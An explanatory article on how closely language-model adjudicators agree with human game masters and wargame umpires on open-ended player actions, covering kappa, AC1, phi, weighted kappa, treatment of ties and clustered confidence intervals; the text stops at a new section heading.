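# Agreement between language-model judges and human adjudicators on open-ended actions

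## Rulings on free-text actions and what it means to agree with a human

In many games, exercises and computer simulations, participants describe in their own words what they do, and an adjudicator, or referee, decides whether it works and what happens next. The adjudicator may be the game master of a tabletop role-playing game, the umpire of a wargame or the instructor running a crisis exercise. Because the actions are open-ended, no answer key can cover them in advance. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read such an action and decide what it achieves. How closely their decisions match those of human adjudicators depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

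Suppose a player writes, "I climb the wet wall while the guard looks away." A human game master asks for a dice roll, while a language model given the same scene lets the climb succeed. The two disagree, but a ruling, meaning the adjudicator's whole decision on one action, has several parts, and they could have disagreed about any of them.

5thSRD's *Ability Checks*, an online copy of reference rules for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, describes the usual procedure. The game master calls for a check when an attempt has a chance of failing, and sets a difficulty from 5 (very easy) to 30 (nearly impossible). The player rolls a 20-sided die, adds the character's modifier, and succeeds if the total reaches the difficulty. On a failure, the character either makes no progress or makes progress but suffers a setback that the game master chooses. A ruling therefore includes a verdict from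 a fixed set of categories (the action succeeds, fails or needs a roll), along with a difficulty, consequences and the adjudicator's reasons.

Comparing only verdicts can misstate how closely two judges agree. Suppose the climber adds 3 to the die. One game master considers the wall a medium task, difficulty 15, so the climber succeeds on a roll of 12 or more, a 45 per cent chance. Another considers it very easy, difficulty 5, which makes the chance 95 per cent. Both call for a roll, so their verdicts match each other and differ from the model's. But the lenient game master's view of the climber's chance of reaching the top is far closer to the model's than to the other game master's.

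Two adjudicators can also agree on whether an action succeeds but disagree on its consequences. Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides by Tom Mouat of the UK Defence Academy, splits success into normal, "culminating" and "unfortunate", and failure into common failure, defeat and disaster. Both adjudicators may rule that the climber falls, but one may decide that the climber slides quietly into the mud, and the other that the fall attracts three more guards.

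The reasons for a ruling matter mainly because they affect the next one. A game master might also allow the climb because the character is a sailor who climbs wet rigging every day. If the model allowed it because the guard wasn't looking, the verdicts match, but the model has confused being unseen with being able to climb. If the guard turns round, the two rulings will probably differ.

The rulebook does not always settle who is right about the wall. In Dungeons & Dragons, the game master decides whether climbing a slippery vertical surface needs a check, according to the copy of the rule in D&D Wiki's *Climbing, Swimming, and Crawling*. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, studied a horror role-playing game and used firmer criteria: an action needs a roll if its result is uncertain, if failure would matter and if it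 is not routine in the circumstances. By that standard the wet wall with a guard below needs a roll, and the model has made what Chen and colleagues call a false pass. They allowed only two verdicts, roll or automatic success, and checked separately which skill the model wanted the player to roll for. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, named the wrong skill in roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the cases where they agreed with the human reviewers that the player must roll.

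### Games, wargames and simulations

Tabletop role-playing is the most familiar setting for such rulings. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built a fully automated game master that invents the story and runs exploration and combat, and they tried it with real players. Other designs give the model less control. Among the systems that *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) surveys, some have a game environment that supplies the available actions, some turn the player's language into code, and some let a person decide how the prose affects play.

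Matrix games are wargames in which players argue for the outcomes they want. Under one protocol in the course notes on opanalytics.ca, players give their three best reasons for the outcome they support, the umpire assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a dice roll determines the result. Because the umpire contributes only the probabilities, comparing two umpires by the final outcomes of their games would partly measure luck.

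*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames and sorted the games by how freely players may act and how freely the adjudicator may respond. Wargamers call adjudication rigid when fixed rules decide the outcome, free when the umpire decides, and semi-rigid when the umpire may adjust the result the rules give. Chess restricts both players and adjudicator. In Diplomacy, players negotiate in ordinary language, but rules resolve the moves. Seminar wargames, matrix games and much tabletop role-playing are open-ended for both players and adjudicator, and the review found few attempts to automate them. It also found no standard method for measuring how well models perform over long games that involve people.

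*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a software library for social simulation that borrows the role of game master. Simulated people state in plain English what they attempt, and a model acting as game master decides what happens. The model must repeatedly determine what state the world is in, what event results from the attempt, what the simulated people observe of that event, and how it changes the quantities the experiment tracks, such as money or votes.

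A later version made the game master configurable, anywhere from free invention to hard-coded limits. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe three motives for using one: to compare AI systems fairly, to get a good story, or to model how events would really go. The right ruling on the wall depends on the motive. A storyteller may do well to let the climb succeed because the better scene is on the far side, while someone comparing agents needs the wall to be equally slippery for all of them.

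*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system that automates a whole wargame in text. An agent called the control moderates the game. In each round of an adversarial game, it collects the plans of all the players, who may be models or people, and has a model "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month, or whatever period the game uses. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt is enough to make the model supply events that no player ordered, such as civil disturbance. Hogan and Brennen report that in the poorer rulings, the model often repeats its text from move to move or makes up plans that the players never stated.

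A narrative like this contains no separate verdict or difficulty level, so to compare it with a human umpire's ruling, someone must first read both and extract something countable. For a crisis between two fictional countries, Hogan and Brennen counted the runs that ended in armed conflict. This happened in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were instructed to put peace first, and in 14 of 20 when both were hawkish. Hogan and Brennen accept variation between runs because they think an open-ended game has no single correct outcome, and they deliberately randomise the model's output to see the range. The counts show that outcomes track the players' aims, but they don't show that a human umpire would have ruled the same way on the same plans.

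*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes Pacific Strategy, a three-day exercise at the US Army War College in which student teams fight over Taiwan. Faculty stayed in charge of adjudication and used a language model to help. Each turn ends with a briefing, a map and a written concept of operations, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty discussed the main results, then gave the model both teams' plans and course material and had it identify where the plans collided and recommend an outcome. They gave it no criteria in this first trial, and it weighed risk against decisiveness, the integration of different military domains, and engagement with allies. When the moves produced large-scale combat, the faculty set the outcome and the model wrote the battle damage assessment. In one case it put the losses of a repelled landing at about 70 per cent of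 two amphibious brigades. The model also drafted intelligence summaries for the students, and instructors edited out its occasional inventions before the summaries went out.

The account reports no measure of agreement between faculty and model, and the procedure could hardly have produced an unbiased one, because the instructors could see the model's recommendations when they made their rulings. They also adjusted some outcomes for teaching purposes, such as making students commit resources to recovering a disabled ship. In those cases, even a model that perfectly predicted the most likely result would have differed from the instructors' rulings, without either being wrong.

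### Three comparisons

Suppose a model gives the same verdict as a game master on 70 per cent of a set of actions. This is plain percent agreement, before any correction for chance such as Cohen's kappa. The figure means little without the human baseline, which is how often human adjudicators agree with one another on the same actions, and a measure of how often the model repeats its own verdict when it rules a second time.

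The wall example shows why the human baseline matters. Suppose 70 per cent of competent game masters would ask for a roll and 30 per cent would let the climb succeed. Two of them picked at random would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always asks for a roll would agree with a random game master 70 per cent of the time, which is the highest rate any model can reach on this action. A model that varied its verdicts in the same proportions as the game masters would agree with one only 58 per cent of the time.

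So no model could score 100 here, and a lower score is not a fault. Beating the human baseline is not much of an achievement either, because the model that scores 70 does so by giving the popular verdict every time, which doesn't require judging walls better than game masters do. A score of 70 would be poor on actions where game masters agree 95 per cent of the time.

To limit human disagreement, Chen and colleagues left out persuasion, intimidation and other social skills, on which game masters vary widely, and kept only scenarios for which several game masters agreed that a roll was due. This gives a clear standard and suits their purpose, which was to test whether a player's phrasing could influence a model. However, a model's score on their test reflects only its performance on rulings where people hardly differ.

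A judge can be compared with its own repeat run without a human. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, uses the term "noise floor" for the share of outcomes that change when the same judge rules on the same actions again. In Epstein's exercise, the adjudicator sets a difficulty and a modifier, a die roll decides the outcome, and the software logs the ruling with its reasons. Epstein had models rule again on the logged actions with the die rolls unchanged, so any changed outcome had to come from the adjudicator. Snow Globe's repeated runs cannot isolate the adjudicator's variation because the players' plans also varied between runs.

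The noise floor also limits how often a model can agree with people. If a model reverses one verdict in ten on a second run, at least one of its two runs must differ from the human verdict on each of those actions. Across both runs, it can therefore match a fixed set of human verdicts at most 95 per cent of the time, however sound its judgement. People are inconsistent too. A game master who asks for a roll tonight might not have asked last week, and the human baseline includes this inconsistency as well as real differences of opinion.

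### Reliable rulings and valid ones

A judge with a low noise floor is reliable, meaning that it gives the same ruling again, but its rulings may not be valid, meaning that they may not measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a model that lets every climb succeed, whether up a garden fence or a glass tower, has a noise floor of zero. Epstein also distinguishes stable rulings from correct ones, and Epstein's experiment did not try to establish which rulings were correct.

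*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven language models that score text (LLM-as-a-judge) in four subject areas. It made small edits to texts, some changing only the style and others the substance being judged. Human annotators decided which way each change of substance should move the verdict. Judges that scored 0.945 for staying consistent under stylistic edits scored only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. An adjudicator with the same weakness would appear consistent but would give the same ruling whether a wall was wet or dry.

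Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case where the goal was to count false claims by AI agents, but the scoring counted any incompatible statement, even an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error under the same scoring, and better judges could not have fixed it because the fault was in the question.

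Agreement with people has the same limit, though how much this matters depends on the game. In a role-playing game, being right about the wall may only mean ruling as a good game master would. But some wargame rulings depend on facts. The War College instructors kept running into questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours, and a whole panel of umpires can agree on the wrong answer.

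Most of the evidence on model judges comes from a similar task, scoring written answers for quality or preference. In both tasks, a model reads free text, which may include arguments in its own favour, and decides whether it meets a loose standard. But a ruling also changes the situation in which the player acts next, while a score leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a ruling on an attempt to climb a wall determines whether the climber gets over and whether the guard is alerted. Two adjudicators who disagree once may soon be ruling on different situations, so Epstein compared single rulings on a fixed script of actions instead of replaying whole games. Epstein also warns that nobody has yet shown that the grading of AI systems' written work behaves like the rulings in that exercise. The same caution applies to using figures from answer scoring to predict how a model will referee.

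## Agreement statistics for verdicts and scores

Suppose a game master and a model rule on the same 100 actions, and each either allows an action or refuses it. Four counts record how their verdicts line up:

| | Model allows | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Human allows | a | b |
| Human refuses | c | d |

Percent agreement is (a + d) / n, where n is the number of actions. It is easy to understand, but two adjudicators can score highly on it without looking at the actions. If each allows nine actions in ten at random, they agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

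Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The human allows a share (a + b) / n of the actions, and the model allows (a + c) / n. If their verdicts were unrelated, the product of these shares would be the rate at which both allow an action, and the product of their refusal shares would be the rate at which both refuse. The two products add up to the chance agreement, pe. Writing po for the observed agreement,

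kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

The numerator is how much the adjudicators' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement equals chance, and negative when it is below chance. The random pair above has a kappa of 0.

### The same percentage with different kappas

Here are two sets of 100 rulings. Agreement is 85 per cent in both, but in the second set both adjudicators allow nearly everything.

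| | Balanced verdicts | Mostly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both allow | 43 | 80 |
| Both refuse | 42 | 5 |
| Only the human allows | 7 | 5 |
| Only the model allows | 8 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Phi | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the balanced set, the human allows 50 actions and the model 51, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. In the mostly allowed set, the human allows 85 and the model 90. Chance agreement is then 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, and kappa is 0.07 / 0.22 = 0.32. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

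The result looks less paradoxical if you consider only the refusals. In the balanced set, the human refused 50 actions and the model refused 42 of those. In the mostly allowed set, the human refused 15 and the model refused 5 of those. A model that allowed every action in that set would also have agreed with the human 85 per cent of the time.

Kilem Gwet devised AC1, which AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents as a paradox-resistant alternative to kappa. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If p is the average of the two allow rates, AC1 uses 2p(1 − p), the rate at which unrelated verdicts would *disagree*. This term is at most 0.50 and shrinks as verdicts become lopsided. In the mostly allowed set, p is 0.875, the chance term is 0.22, and AC1 is 0.63 / 0.78 = 0.81.

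The model that allows everything has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.83, which is higher than the 0.81 of the model that caught five refusals. AC1 is therefore a poor measure of whether a referee can tell which actions to refuse.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label at random, if they favor the same labels. The same is true of the coefficient PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 0.50 and so gives 0.70 for both sets above. Menzner and Leidner treat these coefficients as measuring different things, and advise choosing the main one before seeing which gives the most favorable result.

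Others recommend AC1 as the default. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84 per cent of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues concluded that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. But one evaluator never used the label "community", and the other two used it four and six times. Those totals fit the 84 per cent only if the other two both gave that label to exactly one trial. The panel was therefore almost no help in identifying community trials, and a kappa of 0.04 reflects that fairly well.

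The stronger objection to kappa is that it is unstable when one verdict is rare. The 95 per cent interval around that kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1. In the mostly allowed set above, if the model had refused two more of the actions the human refused, kappa would have risen from 0.32 to 0.44. The same change in the balanced set would have raised it only from 0.70 to 0.74.

The right statistic depends on what the rulings are for. A designer can use percent agreement to estimate how often players would notice a change of referee. To find out whether the model stops the actions a human would stop, the designer needs kappa or the share of human refusals that the model also refused. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers ticking defects on an aircraft checklist. Most boxes should stay empty, and agreement on the empty ones is meaningful if the engineers checked for those defects. Similarly,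 agreement on allowed actions is meaningful if the model considered refusing them.

Gaps between agreement statistics are common in practice. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8 per cent of cases. For those annotators' answers to that question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which imply raw agreement of about 88 per cent.

However, kappa doesn't always reveal when agreement is superficial. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) measured agreement among model judges assessing how AI agents use software tools. When the judges had no reference answer, their agreement rose from 79.1 to 92.6 per cent, and kappa rose from 0.419 to 0.559. The paper attributes the rise in agreement to a prompt that narrowed the spread of verdicts, not to a real gain in consensus.

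In the extreme case where one adjudicator gives the same verdict every time, kappa is no longer a useful measure of agreement. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one and on all 14 for the other. The first value is a true zero. The second is only a convention, because every score was the same and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

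In the horror-game test by Chen and colleagues, the human verdict is always that the player must roll. Kappa on such a set is zero for any model that makes any errors, whether it gets 9 or 99 per cent of the verdicts right. The share of correct verdicts is therefore the only sensible figure for this test.

Many papers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", using bands that Landis and Koch proposed. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. The bands also don't carry over to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because values of the two coefficients are not comparable. In the mostly allowed set, for example, the same 100 rulings would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

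### One number with five names

Phi, the other coefficient in the table, is an ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts:

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that on binary verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, as long as each adjudicator gives both verdicts at least once.

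For allow-or-refuse verdicts, the Pearson, Matthews, Spearman and tie-corrected Kendall coefficients all equal phi. If each allow is written as 1 and each refusal as 0, Pearson's formula simplifies to phi, and the Matthews coefficient is the same expression. Spearman's method replaces values with ranks, so all the refusals share one rank and all the allows share another. This relabels 0 and 1 without changing their order, which leaves the correlation the same. Kendall's method compares pairs of actions. The a × d pairs made up of a joint allow and a joint refusal count towards agreement, and the b × c pairs in which the adjudicators favour opposite actions count against it. Correcting for ties then gives phi.

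Reporting three of these statistics for binary verdicts therefore provides no more evidence than reporting one. They differ on graded scores, which have more than two values to rank.

A positive kappa equals phi when both adjudicators allow actions at the same rate, and is smaller than phi otherwise. Kappa can be rearranged to have the same numerator as phi, and both denominators are then averages of the same two products, (a + b)(b + d) and (a + c)(c + d). Kappa uses the ordinary average, while phi uses the geometric average, the square root of the two products multiplied together, which is never larger than the ordinary one. In the mostly allowed set, the products are 850 and 1,350, so kappa is 350 / 1,100 = 0.32 and phi is 350 / 1,071 = 0.33. The gap is small because the allow rates, 85 and 90 per cent, are close.

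The gap between phi and kappa widens as the rate at which the model allows actions moves further from the human's. For example, if the human allows 50 of 100 actions and the model allows those 50 plus 30 more, phi is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40.

Neither coefficient shows whether the model is more lenient or stricter than the human. A model that refused 30 of the human's 50 allowed actions, and agreed on everything else, would also get 0.50 and 0.40, though players would find it a very different referee. This is why Rao and Callison-Burch want papers to report the four counts, or at least precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of the model's allowed actions that the human also allowed, and recall is the share of the human's allowed actions that the model also allowed.

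### When an adjudicator cannot tell

A referee may decline to rule, perhaps because the player hasn't said how they mean to get up the wall. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that the papers rarely stated how they treated such verdicts. Their own worked example has a human and a model each mark 45 of 100 criteria as met, 35 as unmet and 20 as "cannot assess", though not always the same ones. There are three common ways to score this:

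| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items used | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either adjudicator gave it | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Dropping the items that either adjudicator skipped estimates how well the two agree when both give a ruling. That figure describes all actions only if the skipped ones were no harder than the rest, which seems unlikely. A model could also improve its score by declining to rule on every difficult action. A kappa calculated this way therefore needs to be reported with the share of items kept, here 70 per cent.

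If "cannot assess" is counted as a refusal, the statistic estimates agreement on whether the action goes through. This suits a game in which unclear actions fail, but it gives the same score to a model that detected the missing information and one that refused without detecting it.

Keeping "cannot tell" as a third verdict measures agreement both on what to decide and on when to ask the player for more. It also requires a judgment about how serious each kind of disagreement is. Unweighted kappa treats "allow" against "cannot tell" as equally serious as "allow" against "refuse". If that seems wrong for a particular game, the analyst needs to state other weights, because the choice of weights can change which of two models looks better.

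### Ties and the claim of kappa deflation

Ties cause similar trouble when people compare two answers, and they seem to explain a large gap that one paper reports between model judges' percent agreement and their kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on three benchmarks, including MT-Bench, in which people read answers from two chatbots and vote for A, B or a tie. They call the difference between a judge's percent agreement and its kappa "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench it was between 34 and 41 percentage points for every judge, and they conclude that a judge with a reported agreement of 85 per cent there has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to the balance of the three labels, which makes chance agreement about one third.

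If people use three labels equally often, chance agreement with the model is one third, regardless of how often the model uses each one. With 85 per cent agreement, kappa is then (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78, not 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71.

The likely explanation is that the percentage and the kappa cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate the percentage only on comparisons where the human didn't vote for a tie. They don't describe this restriction for kappa, and they list MT-Bench as 2,391 comparisons with the labels A, B and tie. They don't explicitly say that their kappa includes the human ties, but their results fit that reading much better. If ties were excluded and A and B were about equally common, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.70.

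An invented example shows how this could happen. Out of 100 comparisons, the human verdicts are 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 ties. The model's verdicts are 50 for A, 50 for B and no ties, and they match the human verdict on 68 of the 80 comparisons where the human picked a winner. Agreement is 85 per cent on those 80 comparisons and 68 per cent on all 100. Chance agreement on all 100 is 40 per cent, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

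*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports that GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time when only votes for a winner were counted. Agreement was 66 per cent when ties were included, with cases where GPT-4's verdict changed after the two answers swapped places also counted as ties. The paper puts chance agreement at 50 per cent without ties and 33 per cent with them, which gives kappas of about 0.70 and 0.49. Of the 36-point drop from 85 per cent agreement to a kappa of 0.49, 19 points come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance. Leaving out ties also raised agreement between people, from 63 to 81 per cent.

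RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, allows a check because one of the two answers is always the preferred one. With balanced positions and no ties, kappa should be twice the agreement rate minus one. This formula gives 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-4o, and Norman and colleagues report 0.90 and 0.75. They also ran into the problem of constant verdicts, because the usual way of loading this benchmark puts every preferred answer in position A. Kappa was zero for all the judges until they randomised the positions.

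On a single set of items, percent agreement exceeds kappa by pe(1 − po) / (1 − pe), which is above zero whenever agreement (po) is imperfect and chance agreement (pe) isn't zero. At 85 per cent agreement and one-third chance agreement, the gap is 7.5 points. We therefore learn little about the judges from finding a gap in all 21 of them. Norman and colleagues are right to want kappa reported beside the percentage, but both should cover the same items, and an 85 per cent that leaves out ties should not be converted to a kappa of 0.48.

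### Difficulty levels and other scores

An agreement statistic for scores should give partial credit for near misses. If a human rates a wall "medium", a model that rates it "hard" is closer than one that rates it "nearly impossible", but unweighted kappa treats the two disagreements as equal.

Correlation does take account of order, and many papers on model judges report it. For a referee it has a serious fault. Dungeons & Dragons has six named difficulty levels, in steps of five from 5 to 30, which we can number 1 to 6. Suppose a model always sets the difficulty one level higher than the human does, and the character adds 3 to the die:

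| Action | Human level | Model level | Chance under human | Chance under model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step over a low fence | 1 | 2 | 95% | 70% |
| Climb a knotted rope | 2 | 3 | 70% | 45% |
| Climb a wet wall | 3 | 4 | 45% | 20% |
| Climb it in a storm | 4 | 5 | 20% | 0% |
| Climb it in a storm, in armour | 5 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, but the two sets of ratings never agree on a level. The average chance of success falls from 46 to 27 per cent, a drop that players would notice.

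Weighted kappa accounts for the size of each disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed disagreement to the average expected if the scores were unrelated. Linear weights use the distance between two levels, and quadratic weights use its square, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. In the example, the observed squared distance is always 1. Pairing every human score with every model score gives an average squared distance of 5, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Linear kappa is 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44, and plain kappa is −0.19.

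The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation is the variance between actions divided by the total variance, which is the sum of the variance between actions, the variance between adjudicators and the residual variance. Here those three are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the result is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. The consistency version leaves the variance between adjudicators out of the total and gives 1.00, which again does not reflect the harshness. If a paper does not name the version it reports, readers cannot tell whether the statistic would have penalised a uniformly harsh judge.

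Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and De is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool. With squared distances, alpha is 0.80 in this example. On binary verdicts, it is almost the same as kappa when both adjudicators allow actions at similar rates (0.32 for the mostly allowed set). *Rating Roulette* (2025) adopted it for model judges because it allows any number of annotators, missing ratings, and a distance suited to the scale. The same formula also works for repeat runs of a single judge.

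All three coefficients are fairly high for a referee that is always one level too harsh. They depend on how widely the actions vary, and these five range from trivial to hopeless. If the human had given 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the same one-level harshness would have produced a quadratic kappa of 0.32. The average difference between human and model is therefore worth reporting as well. It would be one level in both cases and describes the problem better than any of the coefficients.

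Real judges show the same pattern of correlating well with humans but agreeing with them poorly. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six models with human ratings of legal search results on a scale from 1 to 4. LLaMA2-70B had the second-highest Spearman correlation, 0.68, but the lowest percent agreement, 26 per cent, with a kappa of 0.07. This might not matter for ranking documents, but a referee with these results would put actions in roughly the right order of difficulty and usually set the wrong difficulty. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those reached the top tier in a test based on kappa.

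Rare categories affect scores as well as verdicts. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators rate summaries of legal reasoning, and most of the ratings fell into a single category, so small changes could move kappa widely, even below zero. On a count that varied more, linear kappa was 0.91, quadratic kappa 0.85 and Pearson's correlation 0.86. When quadratic kappa is lower than linear kappa, the disagreements probably include a few large ones, which are worth examining. Like Pradhan and colleagues, the paper prefers AC2, a weighted form of AC1, for lopsided ratings. AC2 has the same drawback as AC1 when the rare ratings are the ones that matter.

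Averaging grades over a panel also changes measured reliability. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, while the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802, because averaging removes some individual error. The single-annotator figure is the relevant baseline for a game with one referee.

### Comparing consequences

Consequences are harder to compare because one ruling may contain several. One approach is to list the possible consequences and have someone tick the ones each ruling includes. Suppose the human decides that the fall makes a noise and injures the climber, while the model decides that it makes a noise and alerts the guard. On a list of three (noise, injury, alarm), they agree on one item. If the list had 27 more consequences that neither adjudicator chose, such as the wall catching fire, they would agree on 28 items out of 30.

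Menzner and Leidner illustrate the same inflation with a picture that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Annotators may disagree about which it shows, but they all agree that it contains no other animals. A measure such as the Jaccard index avoids the problem by dividing the number of consequences both adjudicators chose by the number that at least one chose, which gives 1 in 3 here, however long the list is. Correcting for chance as kappa does also helps, because it gives no weight to a consequence that nobody ever ticks. AC1 gives such a consequence full weight, so padding the list raises the score.

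### Choosing a statistic

How an analyst pools rulings can matter as much as the formula. Suppose half the actions are routine and half are gambles. The human and the model each allow 90 per cent of the routine actions and 10 per cent of the gambles, but within each group their verdicts are unrelated. Kappa is then 0 within each group but 0.64 for all the actions together, because the two adjudicators agree about which kind of action is risky. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting both pooled and separate figures when a rubric has more than a handful of criteria, and the same seems sensible for types of action.

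| What the adjudicators produce | What to report | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or refuse | The four counts, percent agreement and kappa | A model that allows everything can score well on percent agreement |
| One verdict that is correct for every item | Share of correct verdicts | Kappa is zero or undefined |
| Allow, refuse or "cannot tell" | Share of "cannot tell" verdicts, and kappa with the treatment stated | Dropping hard cases raises the score |
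| Preference between two outcomes, with ties | Percent agreement and kappa, both with ties and both without | Mixing the two sets of items |
| Unordered choice, such as which skill to roll | Plain kappa and a table of confusions | Rare skills make kappa unstable |
| Difficulty level | Weighted kappa and the average difference | Correlation hides harshness |
| Probability or other number | Absolute-agreement intraclass correlation and the average difference | The consistency version hides harshness |
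| Any of these from many adjudicators, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha with a distance that suits the scale | The result depends on the distance chosen |
| Several consequences at once | Jaccard overlap, or alpha based on it | Long lists inflate simple agreement |

A comparison with the human baseline is needed to decide how high any of these figures must be before a model can replace a human referee.

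### Why intervals should resample whole games

Each of these statistics needs an interval to show how much it might change with a different set of actions. The usual formulas assume that rulings are independent, but rulings from the same game share a scenario, a set of players and a referee. In Epstein's replay experiment, the 378 rulings came from only nine games, and each model judge also saw its own earlier rulings in the same game, so one generous ruling could make another more likely.

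The design effect measures how much correlation between rulings in the same game reduces the information they provide. The standard formula is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of rulings per game and r is the intraclass correlation between rulings in the same game. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to groups of test questions. Assuming a modest r of 0.1, 42 rulings per game give a design effect of 5.1, so the 378 rulings provide about as much information as 74 independent ones. For agreement of 85 per cent, the margin of error grows from ±3.6 to ±8.1 percentage points.

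The cluster bootstrap handles this without an estimate of r. The analyst draws nine games at random from the nine, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and includes every ruling from each drawn game. The analyst recalculates kappa on this sample, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. When comparing two models, the analyst should keep their rulings on the same game together in each draw. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also resamples the cases within each drawn group. For games in which each ruling affects the next, it seems safer to keep the game whole.

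Researchers can easily resample the wrong unit. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested model judges on items that often came from the same source, such as 250 relevance judgements on 50 topics. Resampling by source left its conclusions unchanged, but *JudgeSense* reports that for two of its four tasks, the script had resampled individual items while labelling the procedure as resampling by source.

Nine games are also a very small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can fail on small samples and clustered questions, and the bootstrap is also less reliable when there are few clusters. Epstein estimated that replacing one model judge with another, where both adjusted a difficulty set by the rules, changed 3.3 per cent of outcomes beyond the judges' own noise. Resampling games gave an interval from 0.5 to 6.1 points. A stricter method that leaves out one game at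 a time gave −0.2 to 6.8, which includes zero. All nine games were runs of the same exercise, so neither interval accounts for variation between exercises.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had only 15 graded items to resample, and its interval for the difference in alpha between the model panel and the human panel ran from 0.03 to 0.76. When rulings cluster by game, adding more rulings from the same games barely increases the effective number of rulings. In the example with r at 0.1, doubling the rulings in each of the nine games would raise the effective number from 74 to 81, while doubling the number of games would raise it to 148.

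## Agreement on free-text rulings when several answers are acceptable

Percent agreement and kappa need verdicts to count, but a referee usually replies in prose. Suppose three adjudicators rule on the climb up the wet wall:

- A: "You fall. The guard sees you."
- B: "You fall. The guard does not see you."
- C: "You slip off, and the watchman spots you."

The climb fails in all three rulings, so agreement on the verdict is 100 per cent. But after A or C the player has to fight or run, while after B the player can wipe off the mud and try again. The verdicts also don't show whether B is a mistake. Many game masters would accept either outcome, and if so, a model's ruling like B is not an error just because it differs from A.

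### Coding rulings into fields

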